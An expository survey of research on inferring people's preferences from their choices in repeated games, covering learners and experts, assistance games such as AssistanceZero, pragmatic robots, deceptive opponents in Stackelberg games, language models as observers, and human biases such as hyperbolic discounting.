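Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a predictor that sees the actions of a person, the *learner*, but not the rewards. They ask how much the predictor could infer, using any method, while the learner is still learning. In their example, a user of a film service tries several genres before discovering a taste for thrillers.

They add up the predictor's errors over *T* steps and look for methods whose total grows more slowly than *T*, so that the average error shrinks to zero. The answer depends on how the learner behaves, and they consider two models:

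- **A no-regret learner** has a total regret of at most f(*T*), where f grows more slowly than *T*. The model assumes nothing else about how the learner chooses.
- **A logit learner** has an estimate R̂ₜ(*a*) of each action's reward and applies the logit rule to these estimates. The estimates can start out wrong, but they must approach the true rewards R\*(*a*) quickly enough that Σₜ maxₐ |R̂ₜ(*a*) − R\*(*a*)| ≤ f(*T*). Because β stays fixed, this learner continues to choose worse actions now and then, even with perfect estimates.

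Abdel Sadek and colleagues also use three measures of error. The first, the *best-response distance*, is the reward a person would lose by always taking the action that the predictor's estimate ranks highest. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the logit policies that the estimated and true rewards would produce. The third and strictest is the largest error in the estimated reward of any single action. The table shows when the average error is guaranteed to vanish under these measures. The results are the same for one situation and for many.

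| Measure of error | No-regret learner | Logit learner |
|---|---|---|
| Best-response distance | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| Divergence between logit policies | Impossible | Conjectured |
| Largest error in any reward | Impossible | Guaranteed |

The impossibility results have a short proof. Suppose a user can choose between thrillers and comedies and always picks thrillers. This user has no regret whether thrillers are worth 1 and comedies 0, or both are worth 0.5. The choices are the same in both cases, so the predictor's estimates are too. The two reward functions differ by 0.5 for each genre, so in at least one case the estimates must be wrong by an average of 0.25 or more per step, however many choices the predictor is given.

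The guarantee for a no-regret learner comes from an equally simple method. After each step, the predictor assigns a reward of 1 to the action the learner has just taken and 0 to every other action. Anyone who acts on this estimate copies the learner one step late and so loses about as much as the learner did. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best-response distance is at most

1 + f(*T*),

where the 1 covers the first step, when there is nothing to copy. With |*S*| situations, the predictor remembers the last action in each one, and the bound becomes |*S*| + f(*T*). If f(*T*) = √*T*, for example, the total loss over 10,000 steps in one situation is at most 101, or about 0.01 per step.

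This is a strong guarantee, but it gives little detail about someone's preferences. The predictor would assign thrillers a value of 1 and everything else a value of 0, which doesn't help when no thriller is available.

A logit learner reveals more because they keep taking every action from time to time. The predictor can count these actions and calculate the differences between their rewards, as it would for a quantal response equilibrium. The counts include moves from before the learner knew the rewards, but later moves gradually outweigh them, which is also why the inferred *w* in the sharing game approaches 0. If the learner's errors add up to about √*T*, the predictor's total error grows only slightly faster than √*T*. The calculation requires the value of β, and the error guarantee holds only once the learner has tried every action. The guarantee is also weak when the learner takes some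 action very rarely.

The conjectured cases in the table are partly settled, because a small error in the estimated rewards keeps the other two measures small as well. If every estimated reward is within 0.1 of the truth, the action that looks best is at most 0.2 worse than the best action, and the divergence between the logit policies is at most 0.2β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave only particular rates unproved. For |*A*| actions in one situation, they conjecture that some method keeps the total divergence to the order of β√(|*A*|*T*), with no penalty for rare actions. For many situations, they conjecture β√*T* times a polynomial in the numbers of situations and actions.

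Neither kind of learner closely matches a person. A logit learner must eventually estimate every reward correctly, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the limits of human reasoning. For example, someone who hated one horror film and never watched another would not correct a mistaken estimate. The theory also assumes that an action always brings the same reward in the same situation, and it is an open question whether the results extend to rewards that vary by chance.

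### When the process of learning is informative

The impossibility results apply to an observer who knows only that the learner has low regret. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) show in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that an observer who knows the learning rule can sometimes recover the sizes of the rewards too. They study a learner who chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards, like a gambler choosing among slot machines.

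One rule they study is *successive elimination*. The learner tries all the remaining options in turn and drops one as soon as its average is clearly below the best. A much worse option goes early and a slightly worse one goes late, so the timing reveals the gap. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a total of *T* rounds, the observer can estimate the gap as

2√(2 ln *T* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of times the learner tried the option before dropping it. With 10,000 rounds, an option that the learner drops after 400 tries is about 0.43 worse than the best one, and an option that lasts for 1,600 tries is about 0.21 worse. The observer needs no record of the rewards.

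An observer can learn far less from other rules. A learner might try options at random for a fixed number of rounds and then always choose the one with the best average. This learner has low regret, but its moves never show how far apart the options were in value. Even with an informative rule, the observer's typical error generally can't shrink faster than 1/√*n*. Learners who rarely choose bad options therefore leave little evidence of how bad those options are.

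People seldom follow a published rule, and even if they did, a computer agent would rarely know which one. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, allow the observer's model of the rule to be slightly wrong. They try to recover how much better the learner currently believes one option is than another. A gambler who has had bad luck with the best machine will avoid it, so the gambler's moves reveal this belief rather than the machine's true average payout.

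Their method works only while the learner is still exploring. Once the learner chooses one option almost every time, a small error in the observed frequency produces a large error in the implied gap. Under the logit rule with β = 1, moving from 60 to 61 percent changes the gap by 0.04, but moving from 99 to 99.9 percent changes it by 2.3. In one set of simulations, the learner also kept the same probabilities for 500 to 2,000 rounds at a time so that the observer could count the choices. A human player would probably change much sooner.

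Giles and Chan found that a learner can reveal more about their preferences than an expert. In their simplest example, one button gives an apple and the other a banana, but the outcomes are sometimes swapped. If they are swapped half the time, the buttons make no difference, so an expert who knows this presses them at random and reveals nothing. A learner who doesn't know this will tend to press the same button again after getting the fruit they like and switch after getting the other. An observer who sees the fruit can infer the preference from whether the learner switches, even though the learner is wrong about the buttons.

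Similarly, in the sharing game's bonus rounds, a generous player who ignores later points and a selfish player who has always known about the bonus both share 88 percent of the time. A selfish player who discovers the bonus halfway through goes from sharing 12 percent of the time to 88 percent, which shows that the bonus mattered. The agent can use this evidence only if it considers that the player may have been learning.

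Learners were more informative than experts in only some of Giles and Chan's simulations. On the grid, learners revealed more when choices were noisy (β = 2) but less when choices were more precise (β = 10). In randomly generated worlds, a single attempt by a learner revealed less than one by an expert, but a learner's attempts together revealed more than an expert's. An expert repeats much the same near-optimal behaviour, while a learner reacts to a variety of outcomes.

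### Payments to a learner

An agent that can pay the player doesn't have to wait for informative mistakes. But raising the payment for Share until the player switches from Keep isn't enough to learn the preference of someone who remembers earlier rounds, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*. Someone who has done well from Keep for 100 rounds may stay with it long after the payment has made Share better, so the point at which they switch depends on their history as well as their preference.

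Their method works with that memory. The agent splits a fixed payment between the moves and keeps adjusting the split to minimize the player's total reward, while the player learns to maximize it. If Keep is worth 2 more than Share without payments, the payment for Share settles, on average, at 2 more than the payment for Keep. The payments cancel the difference in utility, so the agent can infer that difference from them. Zhang and colleagues prove that this works for any no-regret learner, in a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the size of the game.

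*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) reduces the number of rounds and extends the approach to games with several stages. For games with several players, both methods rely on signals to separate one learning problem from another. Yorulmaz and Başar assume that a player learns separately under each signal and so starts afresh when a new one appears. It is easy to write a program that learns this way, but a person would surely carry lessons over from one signal to the next.

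### Partners who adapt to the computer

So far, the player has been learning about a world that stays the same. When a person plays *with* a computer agent, the person also learns about the agent's moves and responds to them. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that no program can reliably learn to cooperate with every partner who adapts in this way.

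Their proof uses a game in which the program and its partner each pick a number from 1 to *N* each round. The program gets 1 point if the numbers match and 0 otherwise. Loftin and Oliehoek compare the program's long-run average score with what it would have earned by always picking the best single number. Unlike ordinary regret, this comparison takes into account how the partner would have reacted to that choice.

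A partner who never forgives a wrong first move leaves the program no chance to learn. Loftin and Oliehoek exclude such partners by requiring the partner to be *open-ended*. With an open-ended partner, a program that commits to a number for good must eventually earn the same average from it whatever happened before, so no early mistake can do permanent harm.

Even so, a partner who knows the program's algorithm can defeat it. Suppose the program never stops exploring:

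1. The partner picks numbers at random, so the two match only once in *N* rounds on average.
2. Whenever the program settles on a number, the partner calculates how long it is likely to stay there.
3. The partner continues to pick at random until that time has passed, and would start matching the program only afterwards.
4. The program almost always changes its number first, so it sees nothing but random play.

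If the program gives each number a longer trial, the partner waits longer. The program could have matched in nearly every round by committing to any one number, but it cannot learn this from any of its trials.

If a program eventually settles on one number for good, its partner can work out which number the program is least likely to settle on against random play, and match only that one. The program will probably settle on another number and earn 1/*N* per round, when it could have earned nearly 1.

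With ten numbers, a program that explores forever can lose about 0.9 points per round in this way, and one that always settles can lose about 0.8. Loftin and Oliehoek combine the two constructions to show that for every program, including one that decides at random whether to settle, some open-ended partner causes a loss of at least about 0.32. This bound approaches 0.5 as the number of options grows.

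People are unlikely to behave like these partners. They don't know the program's algorithm, they can't wait indefinitely, and even a computer may be unable to carry out the partner's strategy for programs that may or may not settle. The theorem also doesn't restrict what the partner wants. A person who wanted to match numbers would have little reason to pick at random for thousands of rounds, so knowing a partner's preferences could rule out many of the strategies the result relies on.

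Ordinary players can cause a milder form of the problem. Suppose a person counts the program's past moves and responds to the most common one, as in fictitious play. After the program has picked 1 for 100 rounds, it has to pick 2 for more than 100 rounds before this person responds to the change. A 50-round trial would suggest that picking 2 never works. The necessary trial gets longer as the game goes on, so any method that tests each option for a fixed number of rounds fails.

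Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that partners adapt only when they expect to gain from it, or that they reason about the program for only a limited number of steps. Both assumptions seem closer to human behaviour, but the paper gives no method that succeeds under either.

### Partners from a cooperative population

Records of how people play with one another can replace some of the missing information. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) considers a group whose members are all Hannan consistent, meaning that their average regret becomes small against any partner. The members are also *compatible*, meaning that when any two play together, both very probably earn nearly as much as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.

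Neither Hannan consistency nor compatibility is enough alone. Two Hannan-consistent players in a stag hunt may settle on hunting hares, and records of their play would not show an agent how to get such a partner to hunt the stag. Compatible players who are not Hannan consistent may punish a single wrong move forever, so the agent would have to copy their behaviour perfectly.

Even a group with both properties can refuse to cooperate with outsiders. In a 2023 paper, Loftin and colleagues point out that its members could start every game with a secret code and stop cooperating with anyone who gets it wrong. With two moves and a five-round code, each player has 32 possible codes, and the two players' opening moves can combine in 1,024 ways. By the formula in the 2024 paper, an agent whose records contain half of these combinations would get the code wrong about 48 percent of the time.

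An agent with enough records can use a strategy that Loftin and colleagues call *imitate-then-commit*:

1. Estimate from the records how members of the group play in the opening rounds.
2. Imitate them for those rounds with the new partner.
3. Choose a fixed policy based on how both sides played, and follow it for the rest of the game.

Suppose the agent and its partner both hunt the stag in eight of ten opening rounds and both hunt hares in the other two. The partner has averaged 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 per round. The agent can now commit to the stag with probability 0.8 and to hares with probability 0.2. The partner's best response earns 2 per round if the agent commits to the stag and 1 if it commits to hares, so the expected payoff is still 1.8. Hannan consistency ensures that the partner gets close to that best response, and the agent doesn't need to know the partner's utility function.

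This approach needs less data because it has to imitate only the opening. The number of recorded games the theorem requires grows mainly with *N*^(2(*k*+1)), where *N* is the number of moves and *k* the number of rounds to imitate. With two moves, this factor is 4,096 for a five-round opening and about 6 × 10⁶⁰ for a whole game of 100 rounds.

The theorem assumes that group members manage to cooperate within the short opening, which may be realistic for people who share a convention. It is more doubtful that people are Hannan consistent, as Loftin and colleagues themselves suggested in 2023. The standard of success is also low in some games. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, so two players who defect in every round count as compatible.

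The most demanding assumption for a computer agent is that the records include every player's utility function as well as the moves. Someone would have to find out what those earlier players wanted before the agent could use their games to cooperate with a new partner.

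## Choosing the computer's moves from what it has inferred

A computer agent usually has to move before it knows for certain what a player wants. It can work out how good each of its moves would be against every type of player it considers possible, then weight the results by the probability of each type. The expected value of a move *a* is

V(a) = Σ_θ P(θ | history) · Σ_b P(b | a, θ) · u(a, b),

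where *b* runs over the player's possible replies and *u* is the agent's own utility function.

Suppose the agent in the sharing game, which has only watched so far, now decides before each round whether to attach the bonus, and loses 1 point afterwards whenever the human earns the bonus. The human doesn't know how the agent decides and treats each round separately. The agent's only goal is to earn points. With the bonus, the generous type and the forward-looking selfish type both share with probability 0.881, so the agent expects 1 + 3 × 0.881 = 3.64 points. Without it, the agent expects 4.52 points from the generous type but only 1.48 from the forward-looking one.

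Dropping the bonus is therefore the better move only if the probability of the generous type is above 0.71. An agent that considered only the most probable type would drop the bonus even when that probability is only 0.55, and its expected score would then be 3.15 points instead of 3.64.

### Moves that make the reply informative

A move can also be valuable for what the agent learns from the reply. After two rounds with the bonus and two Shares, the agent gives the generous and forward-looking types a probability of about 0.495 each. Only a round without the bonus can distinguish them, so the agent might offer one in round 3.

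| Offer in round 3 | Agent's expected points in round 3 | Probability of the generous type after Share | Probability of the generous type after Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 3.62 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| No bonus | 2.99 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The agent gives up 0.64 points in round 3 by making the informative offer. If the human shares, the agent can leave the bonus out of round 4 as well and expect 4.15 points. If the human keeps, it can bring the bonus back and expect 3.61. The average is 3.88, which is 0.26 more than the agent would expect in round 4 without the informative offer. The offer is therefore not worth making if the game ends after round 4, but it is if at least three rounds follow it.

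Ward, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games*, used informative moves with simulated robots. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves and a follower responds. Here the leader steered three rovers and had to find out which one the follower was chasing. If the rovers stay close together, the chase looks much the same whichever one is the target. The leader therefore predicted the follower's path for each possible target and steered the rovers so that even the two most similar predictions differed as much as possible. It identified the target faster than a leader that steered at random.

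For preferences that vary along a continuous range, *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes choosing the move with the greatest *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely the unknown numbers are expected to be estimated from the reply. In the sharing game with β = 1, one round gives 16 · P(1 − P) of information about *w*, where P is the probability of Share. This is greatest when the player is indifferent, which for a selfish player who looks ahead happens at a bonus of 2 points. The information is then 4, compared with 1.68 for a bonus of 4 points or no bonus. After 100 rounds, the typical error in *w* would be about 0.05 with the 2-point bonus and 0.08 with either of the others. Chen and colleagues also describe a version that weighs the information against the leader's own costs. In their simulations, it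 found the leader's best strategy sooner than a method that didn't explore.

### Helping a player whose goal is hidden

Sato, Ikeda and Wada (2015), in *Estimation of Player's Preference for Cooperative RPGs Using Multi-Strategy Monte-Carlo Method*, built a computer team-mate for a role-playing game in which two heroes fight monsters. All players want to win, but some also want to stay healthy, some to save magic power and some to finish quickly. The program simulated where each available move would lead, then searched 961 combinations of weights for the one that best explained the human's choices. Ten people played with four aims that the researchers assigned, and rated their team-mates out of five. The program that used their estimated preferences averaged 3.85 across the four aims, while two versions with fixed preferences averaged 2.85 and 3.0.

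This program learned for four battles, then helped for the next few without learning more. In an *assistance game*, the computer learns while it helps. The human and the computer share one reward function, but only the human knows it. The computer does well only if the human's goal is met, so it has a reason to learn that goal and the human has a reason to reveal it.

Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. The human builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about placing and breaking blocks. Only the human can see the blueprint. The world has 1,100 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The pair gains 1 point for every correct placement or removal and loses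 1 for every wrong one.

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at this task. It had to learn what the human was building while also learning how to help, and its rewards depended partly on the human's moves. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing.

AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, and works as follows:

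1. A neural network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs: promising moves for the assistant, an estimate of the future reward, probabilities for the human's next move, and probabilities for the block type at every location in the finished house.
2. The assistant picks a promising move to examine and draws a possible human move from the predicted probabilities.
3. It calculates the expected reward from the predicted house and adds the new position to a tree of possible continuations.
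4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times, returning more often to moves that have turned out well, and favours the move it has examined most.
5. During training, the researchers adjust the network so that its predictions come closer to the real house, the human's real moves and the results of the search.

Whether a block is correct depends only on the blueprint at its location, so the network needs just ten probabilities for each location instead of a list of 10^400 hypotheses, which no program could update.

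Training the assistant required a simulated human, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Those that only maximised the reward were unrealistic. One finished 82 percent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 percent in the same time. Those that only copied people's moves predicted the next move best, but their small errors added up. The best of them finished 41 percent in ten minutes, compared with 80 percent for people. A model that combined copying with planning finished 75 percent, and the researchers used it to train the final assistant. The table shows how the assistant performed with the same simulated human on new houses.

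| Assistant | Human's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human's next moves and makes them | 240 | 2.3% |
| Same, then trained to imitate a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-trained assistant and with an expert human. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When they broke one or two wrong blocks, it often broke the rest itself.

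These results are strong evidence that an assistant can act well on very uncertain beliefs about a goal. But the participants had a fixed blueprint, which most people who want a house don't have. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, allow the human's preference to change every round, so each human move has to both earn reward and signal the current preference. They give a method for each player, and together the two methods eventually earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which few computer scientists believe. The guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm and to change policy only rarely, so it is better evidence of what is possible than of how well people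 would do.

### Players who teach

A person who knows that the computer is trying to learn may choose moves that teach it. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) models this with a human and a robot who cook together. Suppose the human wants soup, but the robot expects salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad needs spinach. At one point the human waits. A *literal* robot, which assumes that people act as if it already knew the goal, learns too little from this. A *pragmatic* robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach, and concludes that the human wants soup.

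Fisac and colleagues simulated this game with four recipes. In the pragmatic case, the simulated human also chose moves with the robot's beliefs in mind.

| Human's rationality parameter | Correct meal, literal robot | Correct meal, pragmatic robot and teaching human |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The advantage depends on both sides interpreting the moves the same way. If a human can press a red or blue button to request a red or blue object, using the red button to request the blue object works as well as using it to request the red one, as long as the robot expects it. Fisac and colleagues suggest that people usually settle on the more obvious convention, but they did not run any tests with people.

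Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that a literal robot can be impossible to correct. A human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The tower needs one block at the side and one on top, while the wall needs both at the side. (The names are only for illustration.) A human who wants the wall must place a block at the side. One who wants the tower can place either block first, and a literal robot assumes that they do each half the time. If *b* is the robot's initial probability for the wall, a block at the side raises it to

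2*b* / (1 + *b*).

With *b* = 0.2, the result is only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tower. If the human starts with the top block instead, the robot adds one at the side, which also completes the tower. Whenever *b* is below one third, the human cannot get the wall.

A pragmatic robot can solve this. A human who wants the tower has a good reason to start with the top block, because nobody who wanted the wall would start there. If the human reasons this way, the robot can conclude from a block at the side that the human wants the wall. The human loses nothing by signaling like this, since the tower's blocks can go down in either order. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when the human can signal every goal unambiguously without losing anything, a single round of this reasoning gives the best possible play for the whole game. The proof assumes a perfectly rational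 human, and they tested the method only on this simple example.

The success rate also depends on whether the human is teaching. With *b* = 0.2 and humans who want the wall 20 percent of the time, the rates would be as follows.

| Robot | Human doesn't teach | Human teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic | 60% | 100% |

A person who wants the tower but isn't trying to teach the robot will start at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then wrongly build the wall. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that pragmatic robots are still preferable because they respond more to what people do. This is a good argument if people can see the mistake and adapt, but that responsiveness doesn't help someone who gets only one attempt.

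### Exploiting an opponent

In a competitive game, an agent can use what it has learned to win more. Suppose a human in the penny-matching game digs on the left 60 percent of the time. If the computer always hides the treasure on the right, it wins 60 percent of the rounds and gains 0.2 coins per round on average. But if the human notices and starts digging on the right, the computer loses a coin every round. Hiding at random gains nothing but can't be exploited. The computer can also compromise by hiding on the right in one round out of ten and at random in the others. It then gains an average of 0.02 coins per round if the human keeps digging as before, and loses at most 0.1 if the human adapts.

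In *Exploiting Opponents Subject to Utility Constraints in Extensive-Form Games* (2022), Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues designed a program that exploits a human player while keeping the human's expected utility between two limits. They reasoned that people stop playing if they lose or win too often. After each game, the program works out a range of strategies the human might be using. It considers only those of its own strategies that would keep the human within the limits for every strategy in that range, then chooses the one that could bring it the highest utility. As it plays more games, its average regret relative to the best allowed strategy shrinks to zero.

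The range narrows slowly. The program starts from a general bound, according to which the errors in the estimated probabilities of a player's moves add up to at most

5√(ln(3/δ) / *t*)

after *t* observations, with probability at least 1 − δ. With two moves and 95 percent confidence, this leaves each probability uncertain by about 0.5 after 100 observations and 0.05 after 10,000. An agent that insisted on this much certainty would need thousands of rounds to establish that the human digs on the left more than half the time.

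Bernasconi and colleagues assume that the human never learns or changes strategy, which they call a first step. They tested the program only in simulations. They say the same method could protect the agent's payoff instead of the human's, but that protection would depend on the same assumption, so it would fail against a human who changed strategy to exploit the agent. Other methods they cite guarantee the agent a minimum expected payoff against any opponent.

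### Players who mislead

An opponent who knows that the computer is learning can also give it false evidence. *Strategic Inference in Stackelberg Games* (2025) describes a method in which a leader provokes an adversary into revealing its intentions. The method assumes that the adversary doesn't know the leader's objective. An adversary who did know might respond as one with different intentions would.

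*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a ranger who can patrol one of two conservation areas and a poacher who attacks one of them. The ranger chooses the probability of patrolling each area, and the poacher observes these probabilities before attacking. The poacher is one of two equally likely types, depending on black-market prices.

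| Poacher | Success in area 1 | Success in area 2 | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 3 | 1/3 | −1 |
| Type B | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The ranger gets 1 for stopping an attack in area 1, 0.99 for stopping one in area 2 and −1 for a successful attack. Against type A, the ranger does best by patrolling area 1 three quarters of the time, which gives the ranger 0.5 on average and the poacher 0. Against type B, the ranger does best by dividing the patrols equally, which gives both of them 0.

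A type A poacher can therefore gain by behaving like type B while the ranger is learning. The ranger then divides the patrols equally, and the poacher attacks area 1 and gets an average payoff of 1 instead of 0. The ranger's average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.

The ranger can prevent this by patrolling area 1 very slightly more than half the time against type B, so that a real type B poacher prefers area 2. This lowers the ranger's average against type B only from 0 to −0.005. But a type A poacher who wants to pass for type B must now attack area 2 as well, where they would lose a third of a point on average, so they do better by being honest. Over both types, the ranger averages 0.2475, compared with 0 if the ranger either trusts the evidence or ignores it. Gan and colleagues prove that in larger games, finding even a nearly optimal policy of this kind is intractable unless P = NP.

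*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) considers followers who can choose which payoffs to fake. The best deception leads the leader to the outcome the follower likes most. A consistency test cannot catch such a player, because every move follows from one stable set of fake preferences.

Even a generous player may have a reason to mislead. Suppose a human in the sharing game values the agent's points as much as their own and also counts the bonus. When the agent withholds the bonus as a test, Share is worth 9 to the human and Keep is worth 7. If the human chooses Keep anyway, they lose 2, but the agent concludes that they are selfish and restores the bonus. Sharing is then worth 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 per round instead of 9, so the human more than recovers the loss in one round. In an assistance game, the human would have no reason to mislead the agent, because it would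 attach the bonus as soon as it learned that the human wanted it.

Deception can help both sides. Gan and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which the leader moves first. The follower actually prefers to defect if the leader cooperates, so the leader defects and they lose 2 each. If the follower convincingly pretends to prefer mutual cooperation, the leader cooperates and they lose only 1 each.

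### Language models as observers

A language model can play a game from a written description, without anyone listing types or specifying how to update beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (May 2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B form accurate beliefs about other players and act on them. The models played repeated games with two moves, a version of poker, and a word game in which one player hides their identity. The researchers used simple statistical models to read each language model's estimates from its internal numbers, and also asked it for the same estimates in words.

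The internal estimates were more accurate than the stated ones in four of five tests, including one on the opponent's strategy. But the models became worse at updating them over the repeated games. By round 10, the correlation between their updates and those Bayes' rule requires had fallen below half its initial value. The opponent's first and most recent moves were the easiest to read from Llama's internal numbers. The researchers warn that a rival could exploit this by cooperating at the beginning and end of a game and defecting in between.

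The models also made poor use of what they had inferred. In about 95 percent of the repeated games, the best response to a model's internal estimate would have earned more than the model did. Llama's choices closed only 34 percent of the gap between random and optimal play, and acting on its internal estimate would have closed 96 percent of the remaining gap. Adding these estimates to the prompt changed the models' moves but didn't reliably improve their results.

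The three models, from 2024 and 2025, are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so these gaps may be a different size in newer models. Where such gaps remain, a program could use the language model's estimate and calculate the move separately, much as AssistanceZero separates its predictions from its search. The calculation was easy in the repeated games because the opponent's strategy was fixed. Against a person who teaches, adapts or misleads, the program would also have to predict how its move would change the person's next one.

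## Why consistent behaviour does not by itself reveal preferences

Suppose a selfish player in the sharing game knows about the bonus and intends to collect it. But when a round begins, Keep offers 6 points at once while the bonus comes only afterwards, and the player gives in and keeps. The player regrets this and resolves to share next time, but then keeps again. The player looks perfectly consistent to a computer agent that sees only the moves.

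### How a repeated mistake becomes a preference

Suppose the agent considers two types of player, both of whom count the bonus in full. One is selfish (*w* = 0) and the other is spiteful (*w* = −1). The agent expects spite to be rare and gives it a prior probability of 0.001. Under the logit rule with β = 1, the selfish type keeps in a bonus round with probability 0.119 and the spiteful type with probability 0.881. Each Keep in a bonus round therefore multiplies the odds of spite by 7.4.

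| Bonus rounds so far, all Keep | Probability that the player is spiteful |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 3 (one game) | 0.29 |
| 6 (two games) | 0.994 |
| 9 (three games) | 0.99998 |

The agent wrongly infers that the player has something against it because it treats the player's errors as independent. Under that assumption, a selfish player would have to slip nine times in a row by chance, which has a probability of about 1 in 200 million. The AI researcher Rohin Shah told the podcaster Daniel Filan that such a model treats someone with a systematic bias like a person who flips a coin before every move and gets tails every time. Under the model, the more likely explanation is that the person wanted the bad result.

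More data makes this worse, and good predictions don't reveal it. By the third game, the agent predicts the player's moves very well.

### Modelling known biases

If the agent knows what kind of mistake to expect, it can include the mistake in its model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for *hyperbolic discounting*, a well-studied bias in which people multiply the value of a later reward by a factor such as

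1 / (1 + *kd*),

where *d* is the delay and *k* is the strength of the bias. With *k* = 1 per day, someone prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the 30th day comes, they will change their mind and take the $100.

The tempted player fits this model with *k* = 3 and delays measured in rounds. One round in advance, Share is worth 4/4 + 4/7 = 1.57 and Keep is worth 6/4 = 1.5, so the player plans to share. When the round arrives, Share is worth 4 + 4/4 = 5 and Keep is worth 6.

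Evans and colleagues distinguish *naive* people, who don't foresee that they will change their minds, from *sophisticated* people, who do. Suppose someone prefers a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop but finds doughnuts hard to resist at close range. A naive person takes the shortest route to the café, which passes the doughnut shop, and ends up going into the doughnut shop, while a sophisticated person takes a longer route that avoids it. The researchers' program uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random error.

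In the main test by Evans and colleagues, a person ate at the doughnut shop twice and once took the long route to the café. A model without the bias infers a preference for doughnuts and must treat the detour as an error. The program gave a 0.59 probability that the person preferred the café, and 54 percent of 50 human judges agreed. Both figures are close to one half, so this is weak evidence that people reason as the program does. But the test shows how one informative detour can outweigh a simple count of choices. The researchers also acknowledge that the field needs a better standard than the judgements of other people, who can be wrong about what someone wants.

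A bias that the agent knows about can even make a person easier to understand. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), someone stands near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, while an optimist risks falling in to reach the larger reward, which shows the agent which reward is larger.

An agent that assumes the wrong bias can get a person's preferences badly wrong. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. An agent that attributed this to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

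### Errors that persist over time

The agent may not need to know *why* someone makes a mistake if it expects them to repeat it. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, assume that people choose a whole policy rather than each move separately. The probability of a policy π is proportional to

μ(π) · exp(β·J(π)),

where J(π) is the expected total reward and μ(π) is the weight of the policy before the agent considers rewards. Good policies are more likely, as under the logit rule, but a person who has a bad policy keeps it. The researchers chose weights that favour policies with little randomness.

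The next table applies this model to the sharing game, with the same weights, β = 1 and the points from a single round. It shows how likely a selfish player is to share in the next bonus round, and how strongly the moves so far indicate a spiteful player rather than a selfish one.

| Keeps so far | P(Share), independent errors | P(Share), persistent errors | Odds favouring spite, independent errors | Odds favouring spite, persistent errors |
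|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 80% | – | – |
| 1 | 88% | 29% | 7.4 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 |
| 3 | 88% | 9% | 403 to 1 | 5.8 to 1 |
| 9 | 88% | 3% | 66 million to 1 | 6.8 to 1 |

If errors persist, nine Keeps are hardly better evidence of spite than three, and no number of Keeps can raise the ratio above 7.4 to 1. An agent that starts with a probability of 0.001 for spite therefore never goes above 1 percent. It is right about the tempted player, but it would also mistake a truly spiteful player for a selfish one with a bad habit. (If β applied to the total over a long game instead, persistent mistakes would be less likely and the evidence for spite would be stronger.)

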